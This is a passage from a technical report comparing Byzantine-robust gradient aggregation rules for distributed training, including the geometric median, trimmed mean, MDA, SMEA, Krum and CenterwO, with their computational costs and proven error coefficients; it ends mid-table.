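The usual method is an algorithm that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. It starts with a guess z and repeats two steps:

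1. Give each vector the weight w_i = 1 / ‖z − x_i‖, so that distant vectors count for less.
2. Replace z with the weighted average (w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n).

The method works because each distance has a simple upper bound. For any positive number η,

‖z − x_i‖ ≤ ½ · (‖z − x_i‖² / η + η)

and the two sides are equal when η = ‖z − x_i‖. If the server sets η to the current distance for each vector, the sum of the right-hand sides equals the true sum at the current guess and is at least as large everywhere else. Minimizing the right-hand side is easy, because a weighted sum of squared distances has its minimum at the weighted average. The new guess therefore never has a larger sum of distances than the old one. *FedReFT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning a model across many clients, derives its aggregation step in this way.

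Starting from the trimmed mean (2, 2.67), the server computes distances of 3.33, 2.85, 2.40, 1.67 and 11.67 to the five points. E, the farthest point, gets 5% of the total weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. Three passes move the estimate to (2.07, 2.91), then (2.12, 3.05) and then (2.16, 3.13), where the sum of distances is 21.78. The lowest possible sum is 21.77.

Weiszfeld's formula divides by zero if the guess equals one of the vectors. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a smoothed version that replaces the distance in step 1 with max(ν, ‖z − x_i‖), where ν = 10⁻⁶. Each pass takes O(nd) operations, because the server computes n distances in d dimensions and then averages n vectors.

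They found a good solution within three to five passes and used three in their training experiments. *FedSECA* (2024), which compares its own aggregation rule with several others, also ran the geometric median with three passes. The proof by Pillutla and colleagues doesn't explain why so few are enough. It bounds the excess in the average distance after t passes by

2 · ‖z_0 − z*‖² / (ν̄ · t) + ν/2

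where z_0 is the starting guess, z* is the exact geometric median, and ν̄ is the smallest distance between a guess and a received vector during the run, or ν if that is larger. If the guesses stay about one unit from every vector and start one unit from the answer, three passes guarantee an excess of about 0.7. If a guess comes within 10⁻⁶ of a vector, the same guarantee takes about three million passes. The case for three passes is therefore experimental.

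Pillutla and colleagues designed the method for federated learning, in which phones or other devices keep their data and the server sees only averages, through an encryption protocol. Each pass needs one round of that protocol, so three passes triple the communication. The devices also calculate their own weights, so the method assumes that even a device with a corrupt update follows the protocol honestly during aggregation. A server that can read the vectors can calculate the weights itself, without the extra rounds or that assumption.

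The geometric median is harder to split across processors than the coordinate-wise rules because each distance depends on every coordinate. In each pass, every processor has to share n partial sums of squares before any of them can calculate the weights. This is very little data, but the processors have to wait for one another.

### Where the server starts

Three passes can be far too few if the server starts from the plain average, which an attacker controls. A simplified case, worked out here from Weiszfeld's formula, shows the size of the problem. Suppose that all the honest workers send the same vector h, all f Byzantine workers send the same vector b, and the guess lies a fraction a of the way from h to b. One pass multiplies a / (1 − a) by f / (n − f). The plain average has a = f/n, so after t passes

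a / (1 − a) = (f / (n − f))^(t + 1)

With 20 workers and f = 8, the guess starts 40% of the way to b and is still 16% of the way there after three passes. With f = 1, it is less than a hundred-thousandth of the way there after three passes. In both cases the attacker can make the remaining error arbitrarily large by moving b far enough away, so no fixed number of passes starting from the plain average is robust to arbitrary vectors. The number of passes needed grows with the logarithm of the distance to b.

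Starting from the coordinate-wise median avoids this and adds O(nd) operations. Since f is less than n/2, each coordinate of the median lies within the range of the honest values. Pillutla and colleagues proved that no pass moves the guess farther from the minimum of the smoothed problem, so a guess that starts within a limited distance of the minimum stays within that distance.

The five points show another way Weiszfeld's algorithm can get stuck. Their plain average and coordinate-wise median are both exactly D, which is not their geometric median. The original algorithm stays at a received vector once it lands there, so it would return D. The smoothed version leaves D, but slowly, because the weight on D is a million at first. The guess moves about 1.4 millionths of a unit in the first pass, and its distance from D then grows by a factor of about 1.4 per pass, so it takes about 40 passes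 to get half a unit away. With millions of parameters, such an exact match is unlikely unless someone arranges it.

Extra passes need not cost O(nd) each. Every guess after the first is a weighted average of the received vectors, so the Gram matrix used for SMEA contains everything needed to calculate the distances:

‖z − x_k‖² = Σ_ij w_i w_j G_ij − 2 · Σ_i w_i G_ik + G_kk

where the weights w_i now add up to 1. Once the server has computed G, which costs O(n²d), each pass takes O(n²) operations for any model size. With 35 workers, computing G takes about as many multiplications as nine ordinary passes. Three passes are cheaper without it and a hundred are much cheaper with it, although very long Byzantine vectors would again cause a loss of precision.

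### The near-linear algorithm

Cohen and colleagues developed an algorithm for the geometric median with a much better worst-case guarantee. It finds a point whose sum of distances to the input points is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in O(nd log³(1/ε)) operations.

The geometric median algorithm of Cohen and colleagues replaces the sum of distances with a smoother function that has a parameter t. As t increases, the minimum of this function moves along a curve towards the geometric median, and the algorithm follows it. Standard methods of this kind increase t in small steps and need on the order of √n of them. Cohen and colleagues showed that the minimum can move quickly in only one direction at a time. Their algorithm finds that direction and searches along it, which lets it increase t by a constant factor at every step. It needs O(log(n/ε)) steps, and the searches inside each step add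 two more logarithmic factors to the running time.

For ε = 1%, the log³(1/ε) factor in the near-linear algorithm's bound is about 100 with natural logarithms, before any constant factors. Three passes of Weiszfeld's algorithm take far fewer operations, and Pillutla and colleagues describe the practical use of the near-linear algorithm as unclear. Its advantage is that the bound holds for every input.

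The same paper includes a simpler method that takes O(d/ε²) operations. It processes randomly chosen vectors one at a time, so the number of operations doesn't depend on n. At ε = 10%, it takes on the order of 100d operations, which could be fewer than even a plain average needs when there are thousands of workers.

Both guarantees are relative to the total distance, which includes the distances to the Byzantine vectors. An attacker who sends a vector a million units away increases the total and therefore the permitted error, so the server has to reduce ε by a similar factor to compensate. The first method remains practical because its running time depends on 1/ε only through the logarithm, but the second becomes too slow to use because its running time grows with the square of 1/ε.

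### Median of means

A server can reduce the computation in each pass by first reducing the number of vectors. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, divide the n workers into k equal batches, average the gradients in each batch, and take the geometric median of the k averages. This gives the plain average when k = 1 and the ordinary geometric median when k = n.

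One Byzantine worker can spoil its batch, so f Byzantine workers can spoil up to f batches. The good batches must be in the majority, so the number of batches, k, must be at least 2f + 1. With 100 workers and f = 5, the server could use 20 batches of five. Averaging the batches takes one pass over all 100 vectors, and each Weiszfeld pass then handles 20 vectors instead of 100. With f = 40, k must be at least 81, and the only equal division that satisfies this is one worker per batch, so batching saves no computation.

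Chen and colleagues give the server's cost as O(nd + kd log³ N), where N is the total number of training examples. The log³ N factor comes from the algorithm by Cohen and colleagues.

Other rules can use the same idea. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2024) describes "bucketing", which shuffles the vectors at random, averages them in groups of s and passes the averages to any aggregation rule. Krum benefits most because its cost is quadratic in the number of vectors. Groups of two cut its distance calculations to about a quarter, but roughly halve the number of Byzantine workers it can tolerate.

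### Centered clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, propose a rule that limits how far each vector can pull the result. It starts from a guess v and updates it:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ / ‖x_i − v‖)

In each pass, the rule takes the difference between each vector and the current guess, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, and moves the guess by the average of the results. A single worker can therefore move the guess by at most τ/n per pass. Each pass takes O(nd) time. By default, the rule runs one pass, starting from the previous training step's aggregate, which is usually close to the new one.

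The clipping radius τ is an extra setting, and the result can depend heavily on it. If the server starts from (0, 0) in the five-point example, τ = 5 shortens only E and gives (1.8, 2.4), close to the honest average. With τ = 15, the rule shortens nothing and gives the plain average, (3, 4). With τ = 1, it shortens the honest vectors too and reaches only (0.44, 0.52).

The right value of τ also depends on the scale of the vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, which varies less than a single gradient. Their theory ties τ to this variation, so they use a smaller τ when the averaging is heavier. When they trained an image classifier with τ values of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, its final accuracy changed little, so training can be less sensitive to τ than a single aggregation step is.

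### Costs and settings compared

Sequential passes are passes over the vectors in which each pass needs the result of the one before. The figures in the table don't measure accuracy, because a rule's operation count is unrelated to how far its output can lie from the honest average.

| Rule | Operations | Sequential passes | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | O(nd) | 1 | None |
| Coordinate-wise median | O(nd log n) by sorting, O(nd) on average by selection | 1 | None |
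| Trimmed mean | Same as the median | 1 | f |
| Geometric median, smoothed Weiszfeld | O(nd) per pass | Usually 3, more if the start is poor | ν, number of passes, starting point |
| Geometric median, Cohen and colleagues | O(nd log³(1/ε)) | Grows with log(1/ε) | ε |
| Median of means with smoothed Weiszfeld | O(nd) once, then O(kd) per pass | 1 for the batches, then as for Weiszfeld | k ≥ 2f + 1, plus the Weiszfeld settings |
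| Centered clipping | O(nd) per pass | Usually 1 | τ, starting point |

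## What the cheaper rules give up in proven error

The case for subset search's extra computation rests on proven error bounds. Such a bound limits how far a rule's output can be from the average of the honest vectors, as a multiple of how much those vectors differ from one another. Researchers measure that difference in three main ways. The trimmed mean's bound is nearly as tight as subset search's under one measure but much looser under another.

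### Three measures of honest spread

Let S be the group of n − f honest vectors, m_S their average and F the output of the aggregation rule. Farhadkhani and colleagues measure spread by the diameter of S:

‖F − m_S‖ ≤ λ · max ‖x_i − x_j‖ for i, j in S

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues use the total variance, which is the average squared distance from the honest average:

‖F − m_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖x_i − m_S‖², summed over i in S

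In the paper that introduced SMEA, Allouah and colleagues count only the variance in the direction where it is largest:

‖F − m_S‖² ≤ κ_w · λ_max(C_S)

That paper also writes κ for its coefficient, so this report adds the subscript w, for "worst direction", to tell the two apart. Each inequality must hold for every possible input. It must also hold for every group of n − f vectors, because the server doesn't know which group is honest.

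In the five-point example, the honest points A to D have a diameter of 5, a total variance of 6.25 and a largest variance of 4. The geometric median lies 1.5 from their average, which is 0.30 times the diameter. The square of that distance is 2.3, which is 0.37 times the total variance and 0.57 times the largest variance. A coefficient is the highest such ratio over all inputs.

The total variance is at least as large as the variance in any one direction, so a rule's κ is no larger than its κ_w. The total variance is also at most half the squared diameter, so the rule's λ is at most √(κ/2).

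### Why no rule reaches zero

Suppose there are 20 workers with f = 4, and 16 send 0 while four send 1. If the 16 are the honest workers, every measure of their spread is zero, so the rule has to output 0. But the four that sent 1 could be honest workers with unusual data, with the Byzantine workers among those that sent 0. The honest average is then 4/16 = 0.25, so the rule's error is 0.25 when the honest diameter is 1.

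For general n and f, this argument gives λ ≥ f/(n − f) and κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). The example is one-dimensional, so total and worst-direction variance are equal, and the second lower bound also applies to κ_w.

Robustness therefore reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks. If all 20 workers are honest, their average is 0.2, but the rule still outputs 0. Ruan and colleagues cite a general result that the squared error without an attack can be at least f/(n − f) times the variance of all n vectors.

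### The proof for MDA

Farhadkhani and colleagues give a short proof that MDA has λ = 2f/(n − f), which is twice the lower limit.

1. S and S* each contain n − f of the n vectors, so at most f members of S* are missing from S, and the same number of members of S are missing from S*.
2. The members they share cancel when we subtract one average from the other. At most f pairs remain, each with one vector from either group, so the averages differ by at most f/(n − f) times the largest distance between a member of S* and a member of S.
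3. The groups share at least n − 2f vectors, which is at least one. Going from any member of S* to any member of S through a shared vector covers at most the diameter of S* plus the diameter of S.
4. MDA picked the group with the smallest diameter, so this distance is at most twice the diameter of S.

Nothing in the argument depends on the number of parameters.

### The coefficients

In the table, r stands for f/(n − 2f), and Δ is the smaller of √d and 2√(n − f).

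| Rule | λ (diameter) | κ (total variance) |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | 2f/(n − f) | 8f²/(n − f) |
| SMEA | √(κ/2) | 4f/(n − f) · (1 + r)² |
| Trimmed mean | Δ · f/(n − f) | 6r(1 + r) |
| Coordinate-wise median | Δ · n/(2(n − f)) | 4(1 + r)² |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)) | 4(1 + r)² |
| Krum | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 6(1 + r) |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − f) | r |

The Krum entries are for a slight variant that works for any f below n/2. Bareilles and colleagues have since improved on Krum's bounds. The papers do not give MDA's κ or SMEA's λ, which follow from each rule's other coefficients.

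The factor Δ in the older λ values comes from treating coordinates separately. A different pair of honest vectors can be farthest apart in each coordinate, so the combined coordinate ranges can be much larger than the distance between any two vectors. Allouah and colleagues removed Δ by working with variance. Squared error and total variance both add up across coordinates, so a bound for single numbers also holds for whole vectors with the same κ. With 20 workers, f = 4 and a large model, this lowers the median's λ from 5 to 1.89.

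The next table gives the smallest coefficients these formulas yield for a model with many more parameters than workers. Each cell lists the value for n = 20 and f = 4, then for n = 35 and f = 14.

| Rule | λ | κ | κ_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.50 / 1.33 | 8.0 / 75 | 8.0 / 75 |
| SMEA | 0.94 / 3.46 | 1.8 / 24 | 1.8 / 24 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.15 / 4.24 | 2.7 / 36 | 40 / 720 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.89 / 4.24 | 7.1 / 36 | 107 / 720 |
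| Geometric median | 1.89 / 2.34 | 7.1 / 36 | 107 / 230 |
| Krum | 2.00 / 2.73 | 8.0 / 18 | 120 / 313 |
| Lower limit | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 2 | 0.33 / 2 |

MDA has the best λ and SMEA has the best κ_w. The ranking by κ changes with f. The trimmed mean's κ equals Krum's when f is a third of n, and equals the median's when f is 40% of n, where both are 36. These values are upper bounds, so rules with the same value may still have different worst-case errors.

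### Total variance: little gain from subset search

κ simplifies to 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² for SMEA and 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² for the trimmed mean. SMEA's κ is therefore always two-thirds of the trimmed mean's, which makes the proven bound on its distance from the honest average 18% smaller. If total variance is the right measure, the exponential search gives no further reduction in proven error.

The trimmed mean's κ is 6(1 + r) times the lower limit. This multiple is 8 with 20 workers and f = 4, and 18 with 35 workers and f = 14. It stays below a constant as long as f is not too close to n/2.

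The coordinate-wise median, geometric median and Krum have no such guarantee, even with very few Byzantine workers. Allouah and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which half the honest workers send −1 and the other half send 1. With 1,000 honest workers, a single Byzantine worker that sends 1 creates a majority, so all three rules output 1. The honest average is 0, so the error is one standard deviation. The trimmed mean with f = 1 outputs 1/999 on the same inputs. Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each vector with its nearest neighbours before applying one of these rules. This reduces κ to the order of f/n when f is not too close to n/2.

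MDA can do worse than the trimmed mean by this measure, because two honest outliers can set the diameter without adding much to the variance. The following example, constructed here, has 35 workers, f = 14 and a single coordinate:

- The 21 honest workers send −1 once, −0.02 twelve times, 0 seven times and 1 once.
- The 14 Byzantine workers all send 1.99.

The honest values span 2. The 22 values from 0 to 1.99 span slightly less, so MDA keeps 21 of them and returns a value between 1.28 and 1.37, depending on which one it drops. The honest values have an average of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so MDA is off by more than four standard deviations. The trimmed mean returns 0.14, the median returns 0, and SMEA returns the honest average.

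The example is consistent with MDA's guarantee, which allows an error of 2.67 here. The same weakness leads to MDA's κ of 8f²/(n − f). MDA's λ allows an error that is a fixed multiple of D, the distance between two honest vectors, but the variance along the line between them can be as small as D²/(2(n − f)). When f is a fixed share of n, this κ grows in proportion to the number of workers, while the trimmed mean's κ stays the same.

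### Worst-direction variance: where √d comes from

Subset search has the clearest advantage when honest vectors differ a little in many directions. Suppose four honest workers send (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Their average is (0, 0, 0) and their variance is 1 in every direction. A Byzantine worker sends (2, 2, 2).

In each coordinate the server receives −1, −1, 1, 1 and 2, so the median is 1. The attacker has shifted each coordinate by only one standard deviation of the honest values, but together the shifts put the output (1, 1, 1) at a distance of √3 from the honest average. With d coordinates the same attack gives an error of √d, although the variance of the honest vectors in any single direction is still 1. Both subset-search rules drop (2, 2, 2) because it is far from the honest vectors when all coordinates are considered together.

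The same pattern exists for 16 honest vectors in 15 dimensions, with every entry equal to 1 or −1. If four Byzantine workers send 2 in every coordinate, the rules have these errors:

| Rule | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|
| Krum | 3.87 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.87 |
| Plain average | 1.55 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.29 |
| Geometric median | 1.11 |
| MDA | 0 |
| SMEA | 0 |

The plain average beats the median here only because the Byzantine vectors are fairly close to the honest ones. A subtler attack also affects MDA. One honest vector has a 1 in every coordinate. If the Byzantine workers copy it, all groups of 16 have the same diameter, so MDA may pick one that gives an error of 1.12. SMEA still returns the honest average, because the extra copies raise the variance in their direction.

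Allouah and colleagues state that a rule's κ_w can be up to d times its κ, which allows an error up to √d times as large. For a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000. But the number of workers sets a much lower limit. The n − f honest vectors' deviations from their average add up to zero, so they span at most n − f − 1 dimensions, and their total variance is at most n − f − 1 times the largest variance in any one direction. The error therefore grows by a factor of at most √(n − f − 1), whatever the model size. With 20 workers and f = 4, that is √15, or about 3.9.

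In the earlier table, the κ_w values for the trimmed mean and the median are κ times n − f − 1. For MDA, and for the geometric median and Krum with 35 workers, λ gives a smaller κ_w because the squared diameter is at most 2(n − f) times the largest variance.

### When the difference matters

Total variance and worst-direction variance are nearly equal when honest gradients differ mainly along one direction. This could happen if half the workers have one kind of data and half another, so their gradients form two clusters. The two measures are furthest apart when the differences come from independent noise spread over many directions.

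The table compares the proven errors for 20 workers and f = 4, using the best available bound for each rule and fixing the honest vectors' total variance at s². In the "many directions" column, the variance is equal in 15 directions. In the "one line" column, half the honest vectors lie on one side of the average and half on the other, all at distance s from it.

| Rule | Many directions | One line |
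|---|---|---|
| SMEA | 0.34 s | 1.33 s |
| MDA | 0.73 s | 1.00 s |
| Trimmed mean | 1.63 s | 0.50 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.67 s | 1.25 s |
| Geometric median | 2.67 s | 2.67 s |
| Krum | 2.83 s | 2.83 s |

SMEA's bound is about a fifth of the trimmed mean's when the differences between honest gradients are spread out, but the trimmed mean has the smallest bound when they lie on a line. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean's error is at most f/(n − f) times the honest range. On a line, the coordinate ranges combine to exactly the diameter, so Δ drops out of the bound, which is then half of MDA's.

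### From one step to a whole training run

A coefficient limits the error of one aggregation. Its effect on the final model depends on why honest gradients differ.

If all honest workers draw from the same data, they differ only through random sampling, and training can eventually overcome this. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that with momentum the expected squared length of the true gradient after T steps is at most of the order

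√( (σ²/T) · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) )

where σ² is the variance of one worker's gradient noise. A gradient of length zero means that training has reached a point where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss. The bound goes to zero as T grows, so a larger λ means more steps. For 20 workers and f = 4, the number of steps it requires for a given accuracy is about 5 times as large with the trimmed mean as with MDA, and 14 times as large with the median.

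If honest workers have different data, part of the error remains however long training runs. For training with full gradients, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the squared length of the final gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. G² is an upper limit on the total variance of the honest workers' full-data gradients. With 20 workers and f = 4, the first term limits the gradient's length to 2.7G with SMEA, 3.3G with the trimmed mean and 5.3G with the median.

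The SMEA paper replaces κG² with κ_w times the corresponding limit on worst-direction variance. With 16 honest workers, that limit can be up to 15 times smaller than G², so SMEA's error floor can be much lower than the bound based on κG². The trimmed mean does not benefit, because its κ_w is larger by the same factor.

Better optimization can't remove the floor either. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the remaining gradient length of order √κ · G in the notation used here. They also proved a lower bound on the number of gradients that workers have to compute, with one term proportional to κσ² and another to σ²/(n − f). The second term shrinks as workers are added, which is the usual benefit of averaging. But κ is at least f/(n − 2f), which is always larger than 1/(n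 − f) and stays constant if f is a fixed share of n. In that case, adding workers doesn't bring the usual reduction in the gradients needed per worker.

### The 2026 unified analysis

Most of these results assume that the differences between honest workers have a fixed upper limit G². This fails even for simple least-squares regression, where the differences can grow without limit as the parameters move away from the solution. Ruan and colleagues allow a limit of G² + B²‖∇f‖² instead, where ∇f is the average honest gradient and B measures how fast the differences grow with it. The error floors, up to constant factors, are:

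without momentum: κ(G² + σ²) / (1 − κB²)

with momentum: κG² / (1 − κB²)

Momentum removes the part of the error due to random sampling and leaves the part due to differences in the workers' data. κB² must now also be less than 1 to keep the denominator positive. If B² is 0.1, the ratio κ/(1 − κB²) for 20 workers and f = 4 is 2.2 for SMEA, 3.6 for the trimmed mean and 25 for the median. The median's κ is 2.7 times the trimmed mean's, but its error floor is now nearly 7 times as high. With 35 workers and f = 14, all the κ values in the table are above 10, so the analysis gives no guarantee for any of these rules at B² = 0.1.

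Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, but for an artificial rule that makes the largest error its κ allows at every step, always in a harmful direction. Their proof shows that no analysis based on κ alone can give a better bound, but not that the trimmed mean or the median ever has an error this large over a whole run. Their one-dimensional experiment used a similar artificial rule with κ set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the final error rose with both κ and B². Even the best possible rule can have a κ as low as 0.2 only if f is at most a seventh of n.

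### Garfield's gradient-noise conditions

An older approach asks how noisy the gradients can be before a rule loses its guarantee at a given step. In their paper on Garfield, Guerraoui and colleagues state the condition as

c · K · (standard deviation of the gradient noise) ≤ length of the true gradient, for some c > 1

where K depends on the rule:

- MDA: K = 2√2 · f/(n − f)
- Median: K = √(n − f)
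- Krum: K = √( 2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)) )

The table below gives the values for n = 18 and f = 3. The last column follows from noise variance being inversely proportional to the batch size, the number of examples each worker uses per step.

| Rule | K | Noise must be below | Batch size relative to MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.57 | 1.77 × gradient length | 1 |
| Median | 3.87 | 0.26 × gradient length | 47 |
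| Krum | 7.94 | 0.13 × gradient length | 197 |

On these figures, MDA could allow batches small enough to save more computation than its extra search uses, but the comparison is biased in its favor. MDA's K is its λ times √2, which reflects the typical distance between two honest gradients, √2 standard deviations. Its proven error depends on the largest distance, which can be much greater when there are outliers, as in the 35-worker example. The figures for the other two rules are also higher than necessary. Using √κ from *Fixing by Mixing* in place of K gives 2.5 for the median, 2.7 for the Krum variant and 1.4 for the trimmed mean.

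The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks near a solution while the sampling noise usually remains. Garfield includes a tool that runs a few training steps, estimates the true gradient from a very large batch and reports how often each rule's condition holds. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that such assumptions are often violated in practice, and their momentum-based proof doesn't need them.

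### Typical gradients

A worst-case coefficient has to cover inputs like the one where half the honest workers send −1 and half send 1, but actual gradient noise may be very different. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed, with 16 honest workers and four Byzantine workers that send enormous positive values in every coordinate. Standard tables of ordered normal samples give an error of about 0.4 σ for both the trimmed mean and the median, while the bounds from their κ values are 1.63 σ and 2.67 σ, respectively. An attacker who sees the honest values and picks the more harmful sign in each coordinate can cause a somewhat larger error, but in this case no attack comes close to the median's bound.

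Ranking methods by their coefficients can also give the wrong order. With 17 workers and f = 4, the trimmed mean has a κ of 3.9, and adding nearest-neighbour mixing raises the proven value to 11.9. But when Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on very uneven data, mixing raised the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy over five attacks from 27% to 79%. They suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the improvement.

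## Approximating subset search with pairwise distances

A server can keep much of subset search's guarantee without comparing groups. It measures the distance between every pair of received vectors once, which takes O(n²d) operations, and then scores each vector by how close its nearest neighbours are. Scoring requires sorting n lists of distances, which adds O(n² log n) operations. MDA starts from the same distances but then searches over exponentially many groups. With 100 workers, sorting takes about 66,000 comparisons regardless of model size, while MDA with f = 20 has 5.4 × 10²⁰ groups to choose from.

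### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' rule, scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. In the five-point example with f = 1, each score uses two neighbours. Every corner of the rectangle scores 9 + 16 = 25, and the outlier E scores 245. Krum therefore returns one of the corners, which lies 2.5 from the honest average. This excludes E but loses the benefit of averaging, because the output is a single worker's gradient.

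The requirement n ≥ 2f + 3 prevents f Byzantine workers from scoring zero by all sending the same vector. With n = 2f + 1, they could do this because each vector's score would count only its f − 1 nearest neighbours. Later papers count the n − f nearest vectors, including the vector itself, which works for any f below n/2. The coefficients below are for that variant.

Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, where m ranges from 1 (Krum) to n − f. With m = 4, it returns the exact average of the honest points among the five. Multi-Krum takes about as much computation as Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners prefer it.

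They also describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. But Farhadkhani and colleagues had already bounded its error in 2022, using the honest diameter. For m = n − f, their bound is

λ = f/(n − f) · (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)))

With 20 workers and f = 4, this is 0.54, compared with 0.50 for MDA. The 2026 result adds a bound based on total variance that doesn't grow with the number of workers when f is a fixed share of the pool:

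κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²

This gives 4.4 for the same 20 workers, compared with 7.8 for Krum under the improved analysis. When f is a very small share of n, the bound improves on Krum's once m exceeds about 17% of n.

Bareilles and colleagues also proved that Multi-Krum's κ can't be lower than 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. In their example, with 20 workers and f = 4, four honest workers send −1, twelve send 0, and four Byzantine workers send 0.999. The vectors at −1 have slightly higher scores than those at 0.999, so Multi-Krum drops the vectors at −1 and returns 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. MDA and SMEA also drop these vectors, even though they search all subsets exhaustively, because the group without them has both the smallest diameter and the smallest variance.

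El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan in 2018 to fix a different weakness. A vector can be close to its neighbours overall and still be far off in one coordinate, so an attacker can concentrate all the harm on one parameter out of millions. Bulyan works in two stages:

1. Run Krum, move the winner from the pool to a selected set, and repeat until the set has n − 2f vectors.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

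The requirement n ≥ 4f + 3 ensures that at least 2f + 3 vectors reach the second stage, at most f of them Byzantine, and that at least three values remain to average. The server measures the distances only once, so the total computation is still O(n²d) when the model is large. Bulyan's main drawback is that it tolerates fewer Byzantine workers. With 35 workers, it can tolerate at most eight, while the other rules in this section can tolerate 17 (16 for the original Krum).

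### CenterwO and MeanwO

Yi and colleagues approximate the two clustering problems related to MDA and SMEA, which are NP-hard to solve exactly. Their rules, CenterwO and MeanwO (short for 1-center and 1-mean clustering "with outliers"), try each received vector as a possible centre:

1. For each vector x_i, form a group from the n − f vectors nearest to x_i, including x_i itself.
2. Measure the group's spread around x_i. CenterwO uses the largest distance from x_i, and MeanwO uses the sum of squared distances.
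3. Choose the group with the smallest spread and output its average.

MeanwO tests n groups instead of C(n, f). Its measure of spread matches the score in the later variant of Krum, so both rules pick the same vector. Krum outputs that vector, while MeanwO outputs the average of the vector's neighbourhood.

CenterwO approximates the smallest ball that contains n − f of the vectors. The centre of that ball can be anywhere, but the rule only tries received vectors, so its ball may be larger. The triangle inequality shows that the radius is at most twice as large:

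1. Let the smallest ball have centre c and radius r, and let x_i be any received vector inside it.
2. Any other vector x_j in the ball satisfies ‖x_j − x_i‖ ≤ ‖x_j − c‖ + ‖c − x_i‖ ≤ 2r.
3. At least n − f vectors are therefore within 2r of x_i. The server tries x_i, so the radius it finds is at most 2r.

In the five-point example, the smallest ball containing four points has radius 2.5 and is centred at the middle of the rectangle. The smallest such ball centred on a received vector has radius 5, twice as large. It still contains the four honest vectors, so CenterwO returns their average.

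MeanwO also has a factor of two, for a different reason. Each member of a group has a sum of squared distances to the other members. The average of these sums is exactly twice the sum of squared distances from all members to the group's mean, and at least one member's sum must be no larger than that average. For the rectangle, the average is 50 and the sum of squared distances to the mean is 25.

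### How close the approximations come

To bound CenterwO's λ, Yi and colleagues follow the same route as the proof for MDA, but bound the distance between a member of the chosen group and an honest vector by 2√2 + 1 times the honest diameter. This gives

λ = (2√2 + 1)f/(n − f) ≈ 3.83f/(n − f)

which is 1.9 times MDA's 2f/(n − f). A more direct argument, derived here, lowers it to 3f/(n − f). An honest vector has all n − f honest vectors within one honest diameter D, so the radius that CenterwO finds is at most D. Any two members of its group are then at most 2D apart, and going from an honest vector to a member of the group through a shared vector covers at most 3D.

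Even with this improvement, Multi-Krum's λ is lower than CenterwO's until f reaches three-sevenths of n. Yi and colleagues say MDA was the only earlier rule within a constant factor of the lower limit. That is correct if f can be arbitrarily close to n/2, where Multi-Krum's bound grows without limit. But if f/n stays below a fixed value less than 1/2, Multi-Krum was also within a constant factor of the lower limit.

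For MeanwO, Yi and colleagues bound the squared error by 2f/(n − 2f)² times the sum of two spreads, one for the chosen group and one for the honest group. The chosen group's spread is at most twice the honest group's, so the total is at most three times the honest spread and

κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²

This equals the trimmed mean's κ. If the server solved the clustering problem exactly, the total would be at most twice the honest spread, and κ would be 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², the same as SMEA's. The exponential search would therefore lower κ by only a third.

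The AAAI paper contains a mistake about which rule has this guarantee. Remark 3 in the paper states that CenterwO's κ matches the lower limit f/(n − 2f) up to a constant factor. But Theorem 2 gives CenterwO a κ of

(8f² + 2f)(n − f)/(n − 2f)²

When f is 20% of n, this is 45 times the lower limit for 20 workers and 429 times the limit for 200 workers, while MeanwO's κ is eight times the limit in both cases. The paper's introduction correctly attributes near-optimal κ to the 1-mean rule, so Remark 3 probably names the wrong rule.

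An example constructed here shows that the problem is not just a loose proof. Suppose there are 350 workers and f = 140. One honest worker sends −1, one sends 1 and the other 208 send 0.01, while all the Byzantine workers send 1.98. The smallest group of 210 vectors around 0.01 has to include −1, so its radius is 1.01. The smallest group around 1 has a radius of 0.99 and includes every Byzantine vector. CenterwO therefore picks the group around 1 and returns 1.33, with a squared error about 180 times the honest variance. MeanwO's κ at this share of Byzantine workers is 36, and on these inputs it returns the honest average.

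The printed proof of CenterwO's κ also has a gap. It bounds the distance between a member of the chosen group and the group's average by the radius, but the triangle inequality gives only twice the radius. The table avoids this step by using λ = 3f/(n − f), which implies κ ≤ 18f²/(n − f). Each cell lists the bound for n = 20 and f = 4, then for n = 35 and f = 14, assuming the model has many more parameters than there are workers.

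| Rule | λ (diameter) | κ (total variance) | κ_w (worst direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
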